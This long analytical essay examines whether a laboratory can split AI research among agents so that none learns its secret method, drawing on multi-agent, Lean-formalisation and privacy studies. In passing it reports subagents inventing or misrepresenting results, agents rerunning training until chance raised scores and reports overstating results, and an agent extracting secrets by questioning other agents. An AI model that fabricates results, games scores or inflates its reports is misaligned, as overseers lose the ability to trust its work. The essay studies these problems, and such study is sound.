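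The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from searching more rather than from dividing the search. When Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same limit on reasoning, the teams usually had no advantage.

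Early versions of the system failed when the lead agent gave vague briefs, such as a request only to research the semiconductor shortage. In one case, a subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

A laboratory can supply all of these without explaining the project. "List papers since 2022 that measure the effect of duplicate texts in training data, and leave out work on images" is a usable brief that does not mention arithmetic. But a subagent with this brief would miss a paper on how models memorise multiplication tables, which might be the most useful one. Someone who knew about the project would have to think to look for it.

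Anthropic also warned that teams are a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work. It thought most coding offered fewer chances for parallel work than research.

### Choosing a hypothesis

Evidence on the later stages comes mainly from agents that worked on whole projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, internet access, and GPU credits. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

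Both agents knew what they were supposed to find out. One was asked whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Its brief explained why existing methods fell short and listed three things the agent should produce. The other agent was asked for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Its brief explained why earlier detectors raise false alarms and named four properties of these models that a better detector could use. Both briefs were written to avoid hinting at which approach would work.

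With this information, the agents proposed first hypotheses that the original researchers found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The researchers also praised the agents' literature reviews, although the finished papers cited only 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also let agents choose their own ideas. Each agent tried to reduce one specific fault in a model, such as deception, by searching the literature, proposing a training method and testing it. Starting the agents from ideas supplied by human researchers did not improve the results.

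Neither study hid the question from the agent that had to propose the answer. A laboratory could do so by asking for ideas on a broader question, such as how to clean training data, without revealing its interest in arithmetic. But it would then have to pay for many unwanted suggestions about spelling, formatting and offensive language.

### Building and running the experiment

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published the day before Anthropic's account, argued that agents should share their full histories. Walden Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan gives the example of subagents splitting the work of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird.

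Showing both subagents the original request might not be enough. The agent that split the task may have learned important details from later conversation with the user, or from its own work. Even if both subagents knew all of this, they might choose different visual styles, because neither could see the other's work. Yan therefore recommended using a single agent by default.

An experiment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one agent trains a model on the data without duplicates, and another trains a comparison model on the original data. Neither brief covers very long texts, so the first agent shortens them and the second removes them. Both choices are reasonable, but the models now differ in two ways instead of one. One more line in each brief would have prevented this, and that line need not mention arithmetic. Yan gives no measurements, and the examples show only that the agents' decisions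 have to match, which is a much weaker requirement than every agent knowing everything.

In the later *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) is more favourable to teams, reporting that they worked well at Cognition when only one agent wrote the code and the others advised or reviewed. The reviewer did best when it started without any of the writer's context. It found an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. It could still read the code and look up whatever else it needed, so this is evidence for starting the reviewer fresh but not for restricting its access. The writing agent had to decide which objections to act on, using its knowledge of what the user wanted. When Cognition had agents manage other agents, the managers wrongly assumed that their workers shared their knowledge.

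Running an experiment requires less context once someone has settled the design. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering, except for one bug in the agent software that the researchers had to patch. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent fixed them. An agent could make such a repair without knowing what the machines were for.

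Someone still has to check what the workers report. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator caught all five, but it had instructions to double-check and could see the rest of the project.

### Proofs that divide into exact statements

Mathematicians can make pieces of research self-contained by writing statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) explains that the organisers of large projects drew up a plan dividing a proof into lemmas, smaller results on the way to the main one. They stated each lemma in Lean without proving it, and contributors then supplied the proofs separately.

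Suppose the aim is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The plan could have three lemmas:

1. n³ − n is always divisible by 2.
2. n³ − n is always divisible by 3.
3. Any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

A worker can prove the third lemma without knowing about n³ − n. One sentence describes exactly what the worker has to deliver, as with the primality test in Ought's relay. Lean accepts only a complete proof, so the organisers do not have to trust the worker.

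*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project. Carleson's theorem, from 1966, says that for a broad class of functions, the Fourier series, a sum of waves, approaches the function's value at almost every point. The plan for proving a more general version had 179 lemmas, and its writers wanted each to be provable from its own text and the lemmas it cited. Fourteen main contributors and 14 others completed the project between June 2024 and July 2025, in about 35,600 lines of Lean.

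Dividing the proof took a lot of expert work. The original paper was for specialists and left out routine arguments that many contributors would not know, so its authors wrote a much more detailed version. One organiser then put most of the lemmas into Lean. Some were wrong as stated, and the team had to correct them. The project shows that people can write a plan whose pieces need little context, but it did not test contributors who saw only their own piece, because they worked in public and could read the whole plan.

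AI agents can now do this kind of work on a far larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database.

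The first team used a platform called Prove2Me, which stores lemmas separately and lets an agent use one in a larger proof before anyone has proved it. *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that agents filling gaps in the same files get in each other's way, and that changing one lemma in such files can force the computer to recheck many of them.

*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that tests a split before other agents start on the pieces. An agent that wants to divide a statement must first prove in Lean that the smaller statements together imply it. Ought had no such test for its question trees, so a bad choice of subquestions might not show until the answers came back.

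The test cannot show that the smaller statements are true. Suppose the first lemma in the example claimed that n³ − n is always divisible by 4. The three lemmas would still imply the result, but nobody could prove the first, because it is false for n = 2, where n³ − n is 6.

Finding lemmas that are both true and useful is a separate job from proving them. For Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had already done much of the work of finding them. Kevin Buzzard, who started a community project to formalise the theorem, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's proof follows an exposition from 1995. AI systems can also do some of the planning. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how the Gauss system formalised two sphere-packing results. In eight dimensions it built on a plan that people had prepared, but in 24 it worked directly from the original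 paper. Another system, AxiomProver, has solved open conjectures and formalised the solutions.

A plan usually has to change as the work proceeds. In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), a strong reasoning model writes the lemmas, and failed attempts to prove them may show that one is wrong or too vague. The system can then reword the lemma, add an assumption or insert a missing step. Whoever changes the lemma needs to know how the rest of the proof uses it. A worker who struggled with the third lemma above could make it easier by considering only numbers below 1,000, but the lemma would then be useless for large values of n.

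Long projects often fail because of local repairs, according to *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its system has separate agents for writing, checking, proving and repairing a plan, all working from the same file. In three runs, the system proved 258 lemmas and theorems, including all seven main results taken from two recent papers.

Research on an open question may have to start without a plan. The mathematicians in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) wanted to know which of a large set of algebraic laws imply which others. They could list every question, but they could not write the plan in advance because they did not know the answers, so they developed the plans and the formal proofs together.

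AI experiments rarely divide into statements this exact. A program can test whether a piece of code removes duplicates correctly, but someone has to judge whether three proposed experiments, if they all succeed, will establish that removing duplicates improves arithmetic.

### Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment

Interpreting a result can require knowledge of earlier work. In the project on tabular data that Kirgis and colleagues studied, a test on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the agent's main finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. A worker who had only calculated those statistics would have had no reason to find them surprising.

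The agents still showed poor judgement, even though they knew the whole project. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

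The agents could use a subagent that reviewed the finished paper with only a conference review form as a guide. Despite having much less context, this reviewer noticed the same mistake, objecting that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out all others. It never recommended accepting either paper in any round. The main agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not start again. Since both papers were poor, the experiment cannot show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

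The agents had the full brief, so splitting the task did not cause these failures. Missing context may have contributed in smaller ways. The agents stopped following instructions about page limits and exploration time as the software condensed their long histories, which is similar to a bad handoff from an agent to itself. The bug in the agent software also restarted one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost context. Kirgis and colleagues saw no resulting difference in the quality of the papers, though two runs on different questions are not enough to be sure.

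Less context might even have helped, but the agents rarely asked fresh subagents, which knew nothing about the failed attempts, to try the problem again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw many of the same mistakes.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that also gave each agent a whole project, which was to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated almost identical training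 runs until chance produced better scores, and their reports made the results look more impressive than they were.

Here the agents fell short even when they had the missing idea. Newer models, which had probably read about the human method during training, did not match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. The comparison is demanding because it sets the agents against a human method that worked and leaves out the human attempts that failed. It still shows that more context alone would not have solved the problem.

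AI companies say they already leave many such choices to agents. In June 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That figure does not show how important those decisions were, or whether agents could have made the rest without knowing what the research was for.

### Many agents with the same goal

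Choosing the next experiment is easier when a score shows whether the last one worked. Chen and colleagues gave their agents public tests for ten faults in AI models. An agent would train a model for about 30 minutes, look at the scores and try to improve them. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

In principle, an agent could try to raise such a score without knowing what it measured. The laboratory in the earlier example could ask an agent to improve "test 7" without mentioning arithmetic. But the agent could not search the literature for relevant ideas, and it might not notice if a change raised the score without making the model better at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues did not try this; their agents knew which fault they were working on.

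In an August 2026 experiment, the AI company Prime Intellect also gave its agents an explicit goal, the code and the rules. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method.

In both projects, each agent attempted the whole problem instead of one part of it. This avoids writing separate briefs, and a failed attempt does not delay the other agents. But every agent knows the goal, and any agent that succeeds also knows the method. The teams working on Fermat's Last Theorem did divide a single project among many agents, but they had no reason to hide a proof that had been public for three decades.

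## How much a piece of research reveals to the worker who does it

A laboratory that splits its research to protect a secret method relies on four claims:

1. Workers can do pieces of the research well with little context.
2. A worker that receives little context learns little about the recipe.
3. Workers cannot guess the rest of the recipe from what they already know.
4. The laboratory can afford the extra work.

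The idea of splitting up work to hide the whole from workers is older than AI agents. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) recommends that companies that fear losing intellectual property to online workers give each person a different small piece that reveals almost nothing about the finished product. Such measures take the company much more effort.

How much context a worker needs depends on the task. A little was enough for the lambda calculus, which Ought automated from two examples, for ledgers split every five transactions, and for lemmas stated in Lean. Subagents that received only an instruction answered most GAIA questions correctly. But isolation lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and scattered evidence misled Ought's judges of film reviews. None of the experiments compared isolated and informed agents at interpreting results or choosing the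 next experiment. Even agents that knew the whole project did both poorly.

The extra work varies just as widely. Ought's question trees took at least six times as long as one person working alone, whereas programmers in a crowd lost little productivity once somebody had prepared the pieces. Splitting tasks on long ledgers reduced the amount of text that agents had to process. The extra work is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when nobody knows in advance how to divide the task.

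These experiments provide much less evidence on what workers learn or guess, because few of them measured it. Two results are discouraging. In TeamBench, a planner passed on most of the key terms in a file that the worker was not allowed to open. GPT-3 put Voldemort's name back into a story after researchers had removed it.

### Counting disclosure in bits

Mutual information, which Tran and Kiela used to compare single agents with teams, can also measure disclosure. Let R be the recipe and M everything a worker has read or worked out by the time it finishes its piece. Disclosure is then

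I(R; M),

the number of bits by which M reduces the worker's uncertainty about R.

Let N be the part of the recipe that the worker must know to do the piece well. A worker that knows N has learned at least I(R; N) bits, however carefully the laboratory words the instruction. The laboratory can avoid revealing only the excess, I(R; M) − I(R; N). *MNC* uses a related measure for personal data, comparing what an attacker can infer from agents' messages, tool inputs, logs and memory with what the attacker can infer from the final output alone.

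Suppose a recipe consists of ten choices, such as which texts to remove and how fast the model learns. If each choice has eight equally likely options, it carries 3 bits. The whole recipe then carries 30 bits, so there are about a billion possible recipes.

Suppose a worker has to settle one of these choices, and the best option depends on two others. The worker needs to see both, so it ends up knowing three choices, or 9 bits, which leaves about two million possible recipes. If the best option depends on six others, the worker ends up knowing seven choices, or 21 bits, which leaves only 512 possible recipes. Rewording the task cannot reduce the number of bits revealed in either case, and mentioning a choice the worker does not need would reveal 3 more for no benefit.

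The figures also depend on what the worker already knows. A model that has read the field's literature might consider one option 65 per cent likely and the other seven 5 per cent each. If those odds are accurate, each choice carries only 1.9 bits and the whole recipe 19. Seeing three choices then reveals 5.8 bits instead of 9, because the worker could already guess more of the recipe. Choices may also depend on each other. If, in the original example, a fourth choice always follows from one of the three the worker sees, the worker knows four choices but has still learned only 9 bits. The whole recipe now carries 27 bits instead of 30, so 18 bits remain hidden instead of 21.

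Counting bits can mislead because it doesn't measure how much each choice contributes to the result. Suppose the recipe raises a test score by ten points, eight of them from one unusual choice and two from the other nine combined. A worker that sees only the unusual choice learns 3 of the 30 bits but could reproduce 80 per cent of the benefit, while a worker that sees only the other nine learns 27 bits and could reproduce 20 per cent.

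Bits also do not measure how hard it would be to find the rest of the recipe. A competitor that knew three choices would need about two million experiments to try every combination of the other seven. If the choices do not affect each other, however, the competitor can tune them one at a time in at most 56 experiments. If they do, tuning one at a time can fail, but the laboratory's own workers also need to see more of the choices. So a recipe that is easy to split may also be easy to rediscover, at least for a competitor that can measure the results. It might be more useful to measure how much time or computation a fragment would save a competitor, although the laboratory would have to guess what the competitor already knows.

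### Charging for each disclosed token

A laboratory can also disclose less by shortening the summaries that agents hand to each other. In the model by Anchan and Sen, with one step per agent, the best summary length s satisfies −h′(s) = λ, where h is the handoff cost and λ the loss from each extra token of context. The model has no term for secrecy, but it is easy to add one. If each token also carries a disclosure charge d, in the same units as the other losses, the condition becomes

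−h′(s) = λ + d.

Each extra token helps less than the one before, so a higher charge shortens the best summary and raises the handoff cost. The table uses the earlier invented numbers for a ledger (h = 6/s and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶), with a fresh agent for each of 50 transactions.

| Disclosure charge per token | Best summary length | Errors per transaction | Chance of no errors in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,095 tokens | 2.0% | 37% |
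| 3λ | 548 tokens | 2.2% | 33% |
| 15λ | 274 tokens | 3.2% | 20% |

Halving the summary once does little harm, because the tokens removed were barely worth including, but halving it again does much more. Agents in Anchan and Sen's ledger test also made more errors after shorter notes, although the estimates of how much the handoff hurt performance were very uncertain.

The main weakness of a flat penalty per token is that it treats all tokens alike. The name of a test may reveal more than a page of file paths, yet the penalty would lead to the file paths being cut first. A laboratory would do better to base the penalty on how much each sentence reveals, but it would then need a way to measure that.

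### Local tasks and global secrets

Crowdsourcing researchers have directly measured how much a task reveals to workers. In *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing*, Kajino, Baba and Kashima (2014) wanted online workers to mark the heads in photographs without learning what the people were doing. They took 500 photographs of ten activities, such as fishing and playing the guitar, scaled them to fit 500 by 500 pixels, and cut them into square clips of different sizes. Some workers marked heads, while others looked at clips that contained heads and guessed the activity from a list of ten. The researchers used 250 clips of each size, had 50 people guess the activity in each clip, and calculated the mutual information between clips and guesses.

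Disclosure rose steadily as the clips grew from 50 to 300 pixels across, but the quality of the head marking hardly changed above 100 pixels. Kajino and colleagues concluded that clipping suits tasks that need only a small part of the picture, when the secret can be recognised only from a larger part. A head fits into a small clip, whereas recognising the activity usually takes more of the picture.

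They had chosen a task and a secret they expected to fit this pattern, and some research fits it too. A worker can check that a program removes duplicate texts without knowing why anyone wants to remove them. But if one unusual choice provides most of a method's benefit, the worker who tests that choice sees the secret, however small their piece of the work is.

The measure also counts wrong guesses as disclosure, because a false rumour can harm the person in the photograph. A laboratory would care only about its workers' correct guesses, and might welcome wrong ones.

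### Harmless pieces that combine

Splitting a recipe into small pieces protects it only if nobody collects several of them. In the ten-choice illustration, four pieces that reveal three choices each could together reveal the whole recipe. A worker learns less from two pieces if they depend on some of the same choices. If they have two choices in common, the worker learns four choices, or 12 bits, instead of the 18 bits that two pieces with no overlap would reveal. The laboratory should therefore give pieces that share choices to the same worker and pieces that don't to different workers.

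Celis, Reddy and colleagues (2016), in *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks*, studied this assignment problem formally. They considered jobs such as digitising forms and transcribing live audio, which often split into components that reveal nothing private individually. They defined functions that measure how much private information leaks under a given assignment of components to workers, then designed methods for three settings:

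- **PUSH:** the requester assigns the components. The method leaks nothing.
- **PULL:** workers choose their own components. Some information can leak, but the researchers proved tight limits on how much.
- **Tug of War:** a compromise that gives both sides some flexibility. It provably leaks less than PULL, and the leak does not grow with the number of tasks, even if workers collude.

In tests on simulated and real collusion networks, the methods did better than the proofs guaranteed.

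A laboratory can assign every piece itself, which is the most favourable setting. But the guarantee of zero leakage does not help when a component reveals a lot by itself, such as a choice that depends on six others. Agents that may open any file they find useful are also closer to PULL, because they choose what they see.

Random assignment protects against a small group of colluding workers. By Kajino and colleagues' formula, if a photograph is cut into four clips and there are 1,000 workers, a group of ten colluders has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of receiving at least two of the clips. *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) goes further by estimating from workers' answers which pairs are likely to collude before selecting anyone.

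Someone who steals a log of all the AI agents' instructions gets every piece of the research at once, even if the laboratory assigned the pieces well and the agents never conspired.

### Collecting the pieces by asking

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether an AI agent could assemble a secret by questioning other agents. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Together, their answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. He is probably worried about his heart, although no agent's table contains this.

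The researchers built 119 scenarios. In some, the questioner was after a secret of this kind, and in others it needed several tables to answer a harmless question. The questioner always ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, while the agents answering it ran on one of three models and used various defences. The table shows three of these:

- **Plain reasoning:** each agent thinks step by step, knowing only its own table.
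- **Anticipation:** each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what it could infer from another answer.
- **Joint vote:** the agents share a record of all questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.

The first figure in each cell is the share of secrets that the questioner completely failed to obtain, and the second is the share of harmless questions that it answered correctly.

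| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Anticipation | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Joint vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen probably did not protect the secrets, because the questioner failed to get 31.1 per cent of them and also failed on 31.1 per cent of the harmless questions. The two failure rates also match for Gemini, and they clearly differ only for GPT-5.

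Anticipation protected far more secrets, but it also made Qwen and Gemini refuse more of the harmless requests. The joint vote avoided this increase in refusals. Even so, none of the defences Patil and colleagues tested managed to block the secret and allow the harmless question in more than 61.8 per cent of pairs.

The test is close to a worst case for the defenders, because the researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for obtaining each secret. A competitor that did not know what the recipe looked like would first have to work out what to ask.

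In another way, the test made the defenders' job easier, because agents using anticipation or the joint vote had a list of the combinations they had to protect. Giving workers such a list in a real laboratory would reveal an outline of the recipe, so the laboratory would have to keep it with a trusted agent that checks all messages. The orchestrator is the obvious candidate because it already sees the whole task.

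### Leaks along a chain of agents

Agents that work in sequence can also leak private information that no one asked for. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied chains in which each agent has private information and passes its output to the next. They proved that if each output reveals at most ε about that agent's own private information, the last of N outputs reveals at most (2^N − 1)ε about all the agents' private information together, or 31ε for five agents.

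This limit is much looser than it needs to be. Asif and Amiri assume that the secrets are independent and reach later agents only through the messages. If the agents' public inputs are also unrelated to the secrets, a limit of Nε for N agents follows from information theory, or 5ε for five agents. Their measurements look more like this linear growth than like doubling with each agent. On medical questions with a small Qwen model, average estimated leakage was 0.54 for two agents, 0.73 for three, 0.88 for four and 1.02 for five.

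Training the agents with a penalty for leakage cut the two-agent figure from 0.54 to 0.06. The share of attacks that failed rose from 38 to 82 per cent, while success on ordinary questions fell from 94 to 88 per cent, a fairly small loss. But the training requires examples in which someone has marked the secret, and for a laboratory those examples would contain parts of the recipe.

The amount that agents leak also depends on the software that connects them. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared eight frameworks for running agent teams, using the same documents and access rules in each. Leakage ranged from 0.29 per cent with Google's ADK to 43.38 per cent with AutoGen. It was highest in what agents sent to tools and received from them, and much lower in the answers that users saw. A laboratory's worker might therefore reveal more to outsiders through its web searches than through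 its finished report.

### What a knowledgeable worker can guess

A worker may learn the purpose of its piece even if nobody mentions it. Suppose an agent thinks a laboratory could be working on any of 128 equally likely projects. Its instructions are to report accuracy on long multiplication, which fits eight of the projects. The code contains a variable called "overlap_cutoff", which fits 16. If the two clues are unrelated, only about one project fits both. The metric gives the agent 4 bits of information and the variable name gives it 3, together enough to identify one project among 128.

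Questions can be just as revealing. Yang and Iqbal (2026), in *PromptPET*, give the example of a 35-year-old, recently diagnosed with depression, who asks a chatbot to recommend a therapist in Mountain View. Removing the age, the town and the diagnosis still leaves a request for a therapist. They also tested questions already stripped of names and similar identifiers, and a model could still assign an average of 1.93 labels per question from a list of characteristics and interests that advertisers use.

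Sensitive details are often the ones a useful answer needs. Yang and Iqbal found 7,911 sensitive details in 2,182 real questions to chatbots, and had a model rate from 0 to 1 how much each contributed to a useful answer. About 26 per cent scored at least 0.9, and only 17 per cent scored 0.33 or less. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the answer preserved its original content when details were removed. Removing the least important third of the details lowered this score by 0.09, while removing the most important third lowered it by 0.34.

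Research instructions may well follow the same pattern. In the earlier example of a laboratory that removes near-duplicate texts to improve arithmetic, "arithmetic" is both the word a literature search most needs and the word the laboratory most wants to hide. However, these studies all concern personal data, and none measures how well a model can guess a research method from a metric, a variable name or a question.

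### Neutral names, cover stories and decoys

The simplest way to disguise a task is to give its parts neutral names. A program can change "overlap_cutoff" to "parameter 4" throughout the code and change it back when the work returns, with very little computing. But descriptive names help programmers find mistakes. A worker that sees an overlap cutoff of 8 can tell that someone probably meant 0.8, whereas a value of 8 for parameter 4 looks fine. Renaming also does not hide the material itself, so an agent that opens "test 7" and finds multiplication problems still knows what the test measures.

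Yang and Iqbal compare removing a detail with three other disguises, and each has a counterpart in research:

- **A more general term**, such as "health" for "depression". The laboratory could likewise ask about training data in general, at the price of unwanted suggestions.
- **A false detail**, such as Palo Alto for Mountain View. This works for therapists because the towns are close together. A laboratory could claim to be interested in spelling instead of arithmetic, but the worker might then recommend a setting that is good for spelling and bad for arithmetic.
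- **A decoy**, such as a request for a dentist alongside the one for a therapist. The chatbot answers both, and a program on the user's computer discards the dentist.

Decoys preserve the answer best because they leave the real question intact. The program recovered the right part of the reply in 97.6 per cent of cases. By the researchers' measure, decoys gave 45.3 per cent more privacy than removing or generalising details.

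Splitting a question can reduce the number of decoys needed to hide it. *ConfusionPrompt* (2024) describes a system that splits a question containing three private details into three subquestions with one detail each, then mixes them with decoys. If each detail has eight possible values, hiding the full question among every combination takes 512 versions, while hiding each subquestion separately takes 24 in total. This works only if the answers to the subquestions can be combined to answer the original question, and if nobody can tell which three subquestions belong together.

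Decoys soon become too expensive for experiments. Concealing b bits by hiding the real task among equally plausible decoys takes 2^b tasks in total, so 3 bits take eight tasks and 6 bits take 64. A laboratory can afford seven extra literature searches, but seven extra training runs would multiply an experiment's computing bill by eight.

The decoys also have to remain convincing over time. Yang and Iqbal tested single questions and left out attackers who compare a user's questions over weeks. A research project produces a series of questions that such an attacker could compare. If the laboratory follows up the arithmetic experiment with ten more and drops the seven decoys after one run each, anyone who sees the list of experiments can tell which one was real.
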